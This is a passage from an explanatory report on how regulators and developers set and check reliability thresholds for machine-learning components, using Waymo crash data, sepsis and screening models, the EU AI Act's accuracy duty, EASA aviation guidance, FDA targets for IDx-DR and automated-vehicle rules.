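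| Crashes | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79 to 85) |
| – between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% (94 to 98) |
| – one vehicle running into another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% (36 to 58) |
| – with pedestrians | 93 | 7 | 93% (84 to 97) |
| – with cyclists | 65 | 9 | 86% (74 to 94) |
| – with motorcyclists | 43 | 8 | 82% (63 to 92) |
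| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% (85 to 99) |

The human rates are not exact. People don't report every crash to the police, so Waymo raised the human injury rate using a government estimate that 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82. Waymo made no such correction for serious injuries. The comparison also leaves out freeways and does not adjust for the time of day.

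Waymo did this analysis itself, but it publishes the data so that others can repeat it. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, did its own study and sorted the crash reports more strictly. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It counts only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. There were 64, which is 68 percent fewer per mile than with human drivers. Allowing only for chance variation in the number of crashes gives an interval of roughly 59 to 75 percent. Injury crashes were 81 percent less frequent. The result varied by city, from 76 percent fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35 percent fewer in San Francisco and 4 percent more in Austin, where the cars had driven relatively little.

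Two other kinds of evidence show a difference in the same direction. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study that the insurer Swiss Re led with Waymo, using insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Injury claims were 92 percent rarer than for all human drivers and 90 percent rarer than for people driving recent cars, so old cars in the comparison group explain little of the difference. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead of crash rates, so it can include companies that don't publish their mileage. IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for any of those companies, so none of these rates apply to robotaxis in general.

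### What the mileage says about deaths

Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically meaningful comparison of fatal crashes. At Kalra and Paddock's rate, human drivers would have about three deaths in Waymo's 271 million miles. Even with no deaths, Waymo would fall just short of the 275 million miles required by the 3/n rule. The requirement would rise to about 435 million miles after one death and about 710 million after three. Death rates on city streets may differ from the rate used here, so these figures are only a guide.

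The low number of serious crashes is good evidence that the cars also cause fewer deaths, because most things that prevent serious injuries should prevent some deaths too. It isn't proof, because a car might avoid nearly all ordinary crashes and still have a rare fault that kills people, such as failing to recognise someone lying in the road. Three serious crashes are also too few to show what share of such crashes would be fatal.

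In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, Koopman calls claims that the company is already saving lives "hype". He estimates that Waymo would need about 20 years without a death, at the driving rates of the time, to show that it matches the average human death rate. That estimate is out of date because the fleet now drives much more. Waymo (2026) had reported just over 220 million miles through the end of March, so it added about 50 million in the next three months. At that pace, it would drive 275 million miles in less than a year and a half. Koopman's other concern, whether the cars stay safe as the service grows, does not depend on the estimate. In January, *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) also argued that the question was open. Since then, the evidence on injuries has become hard to dismiss, but there is still little evidence on deaths.

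None of these miles could have justified putting the first driverless car on the road. Waymo says it uses a safety case to decide before release whether a version is safe enough, and later uses the crash record to check that process. Some of its earlier evidence came from simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. Such simulations can show that a machine avoids deaths that people cause, but they can't reveal the crashes that only a machine would cause, because those are missing from the human records.

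### After a software update

The 3/n rule applies to one component in one set of conditions so, strictly speaking, an update resets n to zero. The National Academies committee warns that small changes to a model, its data or its surroundings can have very large effects on a system's behaviour, so developers can't assume that a minor update leaves the failure rate unchanged.

A modest requirement has the advantage that a team can test it again for each release, whereas nobody can repeat 271 million miles of driving that often. If engineers have 15,000 recorded approaches to runway signs, they can run every new version on all of them, as long as they don't also use the recordings to improve the model.

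Waymo's totals combine all its software versions because, the company says, separating the versions would leave too few crashes to compare. A change in the crash rate therefore shows up slowly in the totals. If injury crashes had become twice as common in the 50 million miles after March, the overall reduction would have dropped only from 82 to about 79 percent.

Looking only at recent months would reveal some problems quickly. At 17 million miles a month and the current rates, the fleet has about 11 injury crashes a month, so a doubling would probably be noticeable within about a month. Serious crashes happen about once every five months. Even if an update made them five times as common, there would be only about one a month, and several months could pass before anyone was sure of the increase.

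The best sign that the level has lasted is that the two studies found similar reductions. IIHS found 81 percent fewer injury crashes up to the end of 2024, and Waymo reports 82 percent fewer up to mid-2026. About four fifths of the miles in Waymo's study were driven after the IIHS study ended. The methods differ, so the close match is partly luck, but a large decline in safety would probably have shown. IIHS president David Harkey nevertheless says the federal reporting system isn't good enough for continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion. Companies must report crashes, but not how far their cars drive.

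### When the surroundings change

A component can also get worse without any update. The National Academies committee writes that standard learning methods assume a fixed distribution of inputs and break down when it changes, "as it inevitably does in real applications".

Epic, a supplier of hospital software, reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for a program that hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, measured 0.63 at the University of Michigan's hospital. At the alarm threshold they examined, the program missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised an alarm for 18 percent of all hospital stays. Part of the gap between the AUROC figures may come from different definitions of sepsis. The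 study shows that a reliability level may not carry over to a new place, but it doesn't show a decline over time, because it only compared the developer's figures with one hospital's.

In a more recent case, the Google model flagged far too many women at the London breast screening sites because its thresholds had been set on older scans.

How soon anyone notices a decline depends on how soon the correct answers are known. A car can check a prediction of where a pedestrian will walk within seconds, and the National Academies committee points out that developers can use such answers to recalibrate a model while it operates. In breast screening, the answers take years. If the share of cancers a model detects fell from 80 to 70 percent, a clinic would need to follow about 110 women with cancer to have a good chance of noticing. At the rates in the Swedish trial's control group, this means screening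 about 16,000 women and then waiting up to two years for the interval cancers to appear.

A clinic can much more easily track the share of women flagged. If that share rises from 4 to 12 percent, the model flags about 24 of the first 200 women instead of 8. Dong and colleagues propose similar monitoring for operational profiles, with software that keeps re-estimating the profile and looks for sudden changes.

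These checks detect changes in the inputs or outputs, which may not affect accuracy. They can also miss a drop in accuracy. If doctors began treating infections earlier, for example, the same blood test results might no longer predict sepsis as well, even though the patients' data and the number of alarms looked much as before. The hospital would find out only by checking which patients developed sepsis.

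## Should regulators write down a number?

If a rule had required sepsis programs to reach an AUROC of at least 0.75, Epic's program would have passed on Epic's own figures and failed on those from the Michigan hospital. Whoever writes such a rule therefore also has to decide where, when and on which patients the program must reach that number. Regulators can avoid this work by requiring a product to be at least as safe as current practice, or by requiring only that it be reliable enough for its purpose and leaving the developer to work out what that means.

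### One rule in three versions

For a car that brakes for pedestrians, the versions might read:

- **Numerical:** the detector misses no more than 2 percent of pedestrians closer than 40 metres.
- **Comparative:** the car avoids pedestrians at least as well as a careful and competent driver.
- **Open:** the car detects pedestrians at a level appropriate to its intended use.

The best argument for a numerical target is that someone outside the manufacturer can check it. Every company has the same target, knows it before spending money on development, and can't lower it as the launch date approaches. It also makes the decision about harm public, so people who think 2 percent is too high can object before anyone sells a car.

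The main weakness of a number set by regulators is that the right threshold depends on the design. A legal minimum of 95 percent accuracy for the German collision avoidance network would have banned the more compact design, which needed only 18 percent accuracy to give equally safe advice.

A comparative rule works for any design, and the regulator doesn't have to decide how much harm is tolerable in total. It also becomes stricter as current practice improves. But someone still has to measure current practice and choose a margin, and some components do jobs that nobody did before, so there is no current practice to compare them with.

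Open wording can cover thousands of uses, including products that nobody has invented yet. It also prevents a company from using a good overall number to excuse a serious failure. If a car fails to detect 1 percent of pedestrians overall but nearly all wheelchair users, it satisfies the numerical rule above and arguably violates the open one. But under open wording, the company makes the first judgement about what is appropriate, and it profits from a lenient answer.

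### The accuracy duty in the EU AI Act

The EU chose open wording for its AI Act, the 2024 law that covers AI across nearly all industries. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to "achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their life. A system is high-risk if its use is on a list covering areas such as education, law enforcement and public services, or if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment under existing safety law.

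"Accuracy" in Article 15 means the system's ability to do the task its makers designed it for, rather than its share of correct answers. The European Commission gave the standards bodies this definition, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain. The duty therefore applies to the system and does not set a value for any metric of the model inside it. A company has to list the metrics it used, justify them, and state the accuracy it expects overall and for particular groups of people. In most cases the company assesses its own compliance. National authorities can check later and impose fines of up to €15 million.

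Article 15 also requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy and robustness. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues write that it is uncertain whether anyone is developing such benchmarks. Even if someone is, the clause concerns how to measure these properties, and better measurement would not establish how accurate or robust a company's system has to be.

More detail should come from prEN 18229-2, a standard on accuracy and robustness that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing. Once the EU has officially adopted such a standard, a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the corresponding duty, though it may also show compliance in some other way. In January 2026 the standards bodies still listed the document as "under drafting".

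Nobody has to meet the accuracy duty yet. The EU amended the Act in 2026, and Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the duties for the listed uses now begin on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. The other high-risk systems, those in products already covered by their own safety laws, have until August 2028. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and concludes that the EU has only gained time. The delay gives the standards bodies longer to finish, but it doesn't make the threshold easier to choose.

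### Four choices behind one score

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues identify four choices that determine whether a system's accuracy is appropriate: which metrics to use, how to balance them, how to measure them, and where to set the threshold. They use melanoma detection as an example and note that fraud detection raises similar problems.

Suppose a program checks 10,000 benefit claims, of which 100 are fraudulent. It catches 70 of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 990 of the 9,900 honest ones. Suppose also that the law requires a score of at least 80 percent but does not name the metric.

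| Metric | What it measures | Score | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Claims classified correctly | 89.8% | Yes |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of the success rates on fraudulent and honest claims | 80.0% | Yes |
| Recall | Fraudulent claims caught | 70.0% | No |
| F1-score | Combination of precision and recall | 12.1% | No |
| Precision | Flagged claims that are fraudulent | 6.6% | No |

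The company could pass by choosing either of the first two metrics. The Act requires it to justify its choice, but neither the Act nor existing standards specify which metric to use in which context or what a good justification looks like.

Balancing metrics is difficult even for someone who knows which errors matter most. The F-score has a setting, β, that gives recall more weight as it rises. The F1-score in the table uses a β of 1. The program's score rises to 24 percent when β is 2, 45 percent when it is 4 and 61 percent when it is 8. An official who decided that recall matters twice as much as precision could not easily tell which setting expresses this. An auditor who saw only the final score would find it even harder to work out what the company had prioritised. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that the Act explicitly requires separate figures for different groups of people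 but not for different metrics, although the same reasoning may apply to metrics.

To calculate the metrics, the company needs test cases that resemble the ones the program will handle. Developers often use *stratified sampling*, which keeps the proportions of chosen characteristics the same in the test data as in the full dataset. This becomes difficult with several characteristics. A test set of 1,000 claims could have the right share of women and the right share of migrants but hardly any migrant women, and the program could then handle their claims badly without anyone noticing. If one person has submitted several claims, the developers also have to put them all in either the training data or the test data. Otherwise the test partly measures whether the program recognises people from its training data.

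The measurement is also uncertain. The program caught 70 of 100 fraudulent claims, so its true recall is between about 60 and 78 percent, with 95 percent confidence. A legal minimum of 65 percent would be ambiguous unless it specified whether it applied to the measured recall or to the lower end of the interval.

The threshold depends on what happens after the program flags a claim. If an official examines each flagged claim while payments continue, 990 false alarms take up staff time, but if the program stops payments automatically, 990 honest people lose their income for a while. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues make the same point about medicine, where a program that replaces a specialist's check-up needs to perform better than one that adds to a general practitioner's visit. They also ask whether a system has to beat people on one metric or on all of them, and whether every group has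 to clear the threshold.

### Why the standard will probably leave the threshold open

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the European standard to describe how to choose, measure and document metrics, and to leave the threshold to companies and eventually to enforcement agencies. European standards bodies usually avoid hard questions about values. The Act also covers very different uses, and researchers have not agreed on acceptable error rates for most of them. Existing international standards on software testing and machine learning likewise concentrate on procedure. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also doubt that the two narrower documents CEN and CENELEC are preparing, on computer vision and on language, will set a threshold.

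A procedural standard could still make a company's figures much more informative. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) says that standards can require companies to report confidence intervals for safety-relevant metrics, the conditions in which a result is valid, and how much results vary between runs and between types of hardware. Instead of claiming "70 percent recall", the developer of the benefits program would then have to claim something like "60 to 78 percent recall on claims filed in one city in 2026". Officials in another city could then see that the figure might not apply to them.

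Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues conclude that "prescriptive metrics or uniform thresholds cannot work" under the Act. Their argument is convincing for one threshold across all high-risk uses, but less so for a single, well-defined use, such as detecting one eye disease in one kind of patient, because that removes much of the variety that makes a general number impossible. Regulators of aircraft, medical devices and cars, who write rules for narrower uses, have all used numbers.

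### Aviation: a number for the aircraft, a derivation for the component

EASA has to connect aviation's limits on failures to metrics for learned components, such as recall, and also take account of the AI Act. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which it describes as a response to the chapter of the Act that contains Article 15.

The proposal grew out of the agency's 2024 guidance, in which engineers define performance metrics for the learned component only after setting the safety objectives, choosing a system architecture and assigning a level of rigour to development. In the same guidance, EASA wants the risk from introducing AI to be no higher than that from an equivalent traditional system.

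EASA therefore uses all three kinds of rule at different levels. A number limits failures of the aircraft, and a comparison limits the added risk from AI. The company proposes the component's threshold and has to show how it follows from the other two rules. The guidance also requires a link between performance metrics and the safety assessment. *AI Safety* (2025), a paper for a European helicopter conference, responds to this requirement by connecting the metrics of a yes-or-no classifier to the ways it can fail. In a warning system, for example, a miss means that no warning is given when one is needed, and a false alarm means a needless warning. If the two failures belong to different severity classes, the classifier needs a different limit for each.

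EASA explains in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that the 2025 proposal would require organisations to "define measurable performance indicators", detect deviations from them and keep records. The agency would also limit how critical an AI system's function may be at first, and it would forbid safety-related systems from learning while in use. The limit on critical functions partly replaces a strict numerical requirement. Nobody can show by testing that a component fails only once in a billion hours, and EASA doesn't have to judge such a claim if it keeps learned components out of functions that need that level of reliability.

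In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a new draft of its guidance, open for comments until 12 August. The draft adds techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. It also covers advanced automation, where the person in charge may be somewhere else or absent. Advanced automation matters for thresholds because a lenient threshold is often acceptable only because a person is also keeping a lookout, as with the runway signs.

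In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) suggests questions that authorities could ask applicants. One is how they verify that a model does its job "at an appropriate level of performance". The AI Act uses similar wording, and neither gives a number. The agency wants the amount of evidence to match both the risk and how far people rely on the system. For example, if somebody fully and independently checks everything an AI tool produces, the tool may not need formal approval.

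None of this is final. EASA took comments on its 2025 proposal until 10 March 2026. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026, which would apply the framework to each part of aviation. That proposal was not among the agency's latest consultations in July. The joint standard from SAE International and EUROCAE is also still a draft.

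### Medicine: targets for one eye-disease detector

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has accepted explicit numerical targets for a machine learning product. In April 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, the first autonomous detector of diabetic eye disease and the program tested in the 900-patient trial. Before the trial, the developers and the FDA had agreed on targets of 85 percent for sensitivity (another name for recall) and 82.5 percent for specificity. The program reached 87.2 percent sensitivity and 90.7 percent specificity.

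Supporters of the targets usually defend them by comparison with eye doctors. In earlier studies that used a similar reference standard, ophthalmologists who examined patients directly detected 33 to 73 percent of cases, so 85 percent was demanding by comparison. The targets do not seem to come from a calculation of how many missed cases society would tolerate.

The result also shows that the wording of a numerical target can determine whether a program passes. The measured sensitivity was above 85 percent, but the 95 percent interval ran from 81.8 to 91.2 percent, so the true sensitivity may not have been. If the FDA had required the whole interval to lie above the target, the program would have had to detect about 90 percent of the cases in a trial of that size.

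The numbers applied to the product in use, with clinic staff taking the pictures on a specified camera, so they were a stricter test than a score on a stored collection of good photographs. But they applied only to this product. The FDA's general rule for this type of software required makers to test sensitivity and specificity under the expected conditions of use, but set no minimum for either. A later maker therefore has to justify its own targets, and the first product is an obvious comparison.

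The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI in medical devices continues in this direction. It recommends that makers describe their test data, report results with their uncertainty and for relevant patient groups, and plan how to monitor the device. Under separate guidance on updates, a maker can submit a plan that describes future changes to a model, with the tests and acceptance thresholds for each. If the FDA approves the plan, the maker doesn't need a new application to release an update that meets those thresholds. Each threshold is then a number that binds the maker, although the maker proposed it.

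Many medical programs only advise a doctor, who remains responsible for the patient. The National Academies committee contrasts this with most safety-critical engineering, where makers must show before deployment that a system is safe without relying on a person to step in. An autonomous program such as IDx-DR is closer to that kind of engineering, so regulators have good reason to ask for firmer targets.

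### Cars: a death rate, a good driver and a model driver

Regulators of automated cars have expressed nearly the same aim in very different ways. The standards below all apply to the driving system as installed in the vehicle, and none sets a miss rate for a camera or a detector.

| Rule | Standard | Form |
|---|---|---|
| EU rules for fully automated vehicles, 2022 | About one death in 10 million hours of operation | Indicative number |
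| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, 2024 | At least as safe as careful and competent human drivers | Comparison |
| UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping, 2020 | Avoid crashes that a competent and careful driver would avoid | Comparison, with a numerical model of the driver |

The EU figure is comparable with the record of human drivers. At an average speed of 50 km/h, the German rate of one death in 250 million kilometres corresponds to one in 5 million hours. The EU figure is about half that rate. By the 3/n rule, showing that a vehicle meets the EU figure would take 30 million hours without a death, or 1.5 billion kilometres at the same speed. That is more than three times as far as Waymo has driven without a human driver.

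A manufacturer can't produce this evidence before approval, and the EU does not require it. Under the rules, the figure is indicative, and manufacturers may use other metrics and methods if they can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport. The number is a starting point for the calculations and arguments in the manufacturer's file, and a court or an inspector could not use it as a simple pass mark.

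British law sets no crash rate. Ministers must issue a statement of safety principles that secures the standard in the table and also improves road safety overall. That standard still implies a crash rate below the average for all drivers. Suppose that drunk, tired and distracted drivers cover 5 percent of the distance and cause 30 percent of serious crashes. The remaining drivers then have a serious crash rate of 0.70 / 0.95, or about 74 percent of the average, so a car that only matched the average would fail. These percentages are invented, and the real ones would be hard to establish because nobody records how carefully people drive when they don't crash. Someone will still have to estimate the required rate to decide whether a car qualifies.

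The guidance in the UN's lane-keeping regulation gives numbers for part of its comparison with a human driver. When another car cuts in, the model driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk, needs another 0.75 seconds before braking, and then brakes at up to 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity. At 60 km/h this driver covers about 19 metres before the brakes act. Engineers can simulate the same cut-in with the model driver and with the automated system, which should avoid the crash if the model driver does.

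This turns a vague human standard into something testers can apply. It applies to the whole system, so a manufacturer can make up for a slow detector with a larger following distance. But the guidance covers only a few kinds of situation, and a car could outperform the model driver in all of them and still fail to recognise a fallen cyclist.

The newest UN text covers automated driving in general. The working party that wrote it approved the draft in January 2026 and sent it for a vote planned for June. The draft relies mainly on a safety case, an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety, tests on tracks and roads, and reports from vehicles in use. It still uses the careful human driver as its point of reference and sets no maximum crash rate.

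When a regulator gets involved limits the kind of rule it can apply. The National Academies committee writes that in the United States, the aviation authority usually takes part early in the development of a safety system, while the road safety agency more often comes in near the end. A regulator involved from the start can question how engineers derived a component's threshold, but one that sees only the finished car has to judge mainly by what the car does.

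### Challenge problems as evidence for a rule

The Commission could use the benchmark clause in Article 15 to try the challenge problems that Corso and colleagues propose, by encouraging contests in which teams build and test whole systems. A contest on camera-based landing, for example, might show that a detector with one error in 1,000 landings is sufficient when paired with a monitor that catches 99 percent of its errors.

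A regulator could publish this combination as one accepted way to comply, and let a company with a different design present its own evidence. This would give small companies a known route to approval. Aviation rules already work like this. EASA issues its specifications together with "acceptable means of compliance", which companies may replace with an equivalent method. European harmonised standards have a similar status.

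Someone has to choose the task first. In one series of industrial AI challenges, the sponsoring company provides the problem and chooses the metrics behind the overall score. This is reasonable for a company looking for a useful product, but it would be a poor basis for a rule. A manufacturer whose landing system works badly in haze could propose a contest in clear daylight, and none of the resulting requirements would cover haze. A public body would have to choose the operational domain, with advice from companies, pilots and others who know which cases are difficult.

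A regulator would also have to decide how much harm is tolerable. Changing the limit from one harmful landing in 100,000 to one in a million makes every derived requirement about ten times as strict, even if there is no new experimental evidence.

Teams may also design for the test. Suppose a team submits 50 inadequate versions of a system, each with an independent 1 percent chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 percent. With ten such teams, at least one inadequate system would almost certainly pass. Organisers can limit the number of attempts and keep the final scenarios secret, but they then have to replace the scenarios regularly because each result reveals something about them. Secrecy also makes it harder for companies to challenge an unfair scenario.

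In the Stanford study of 500 image models, a good score on one metric was poor evidence of a good score on another, so a general certificate of reliability would be poor evidence of the aspect a particular user needs. CSET concludes from the study that trying to create a single technical specification or test procedure for reliability "would be mistaken". Regulators should instead work out which aspects of reliability matter for each use and how to test them.

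This argument counts against setting one number for all uses, but it doesn't rule out a number for a particular use. But a serious challenge problem needs a simulator, data, several teams and years of work. Regulators could justify that for landing aircraft or driving on motorways, where many companies are building similar systems and errors can kill, but hardly for every program that marks exams or checks benefit claims. For most of the uses on the AI Act's list, the realistic choice is between a comparison with current practice and a threshold that the developer sets and defends.

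### Who should set the tolerable harm

The rules give this decision to different people. In aviation, the authorities fix the tolerable failure rate for each severity class. For the eye-disease detector, the company and the FDA agreed on the targets. In Britain, ministers write the safety principles and must put them before Parliament. Under the AI Act, the provider decides first, and an authority or a court may later disagree.

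Leaving the decision to the provider is practical because the provider knows the system and its likely uses, and there are far more high-risk systems than officials who could set a threshold for each. But the provider doesn't bear most of the harm. In the benefits example, every wrongly flagged claim harms the claimant more than it harms the software company. Two companies could also choose different limits for the same job, so people in one city could face twice as many false accusations as people in another.

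An authority can represent the people who bear the errors, but it needs staff who understand what a company has done. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues say that auditors and regulators will have to build this expertise, and that decisions about thresholds need open disagreement and views from several disciplines. The National Academies committee wants manufacturers to show that a system is safe enough before it is widely used, instead of waiting for accidents. It also suggests that groups planning to deploy machine learning in safety-critical systems should face a review like the one US researchers go through before experiments on people. Reviewers could then question a proposed limit before anyone was exposed to the system.

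An easier improvement would be to make developers publish the limit they chose, how they chose it and what they compared it with. The AI Act already requires much of this information in the technical documentation, but that file is for the authorities. A person whose benefits stop because of a false alarm has no general right to read it, so they cannot find out how many false alarms the company considered acceptable.
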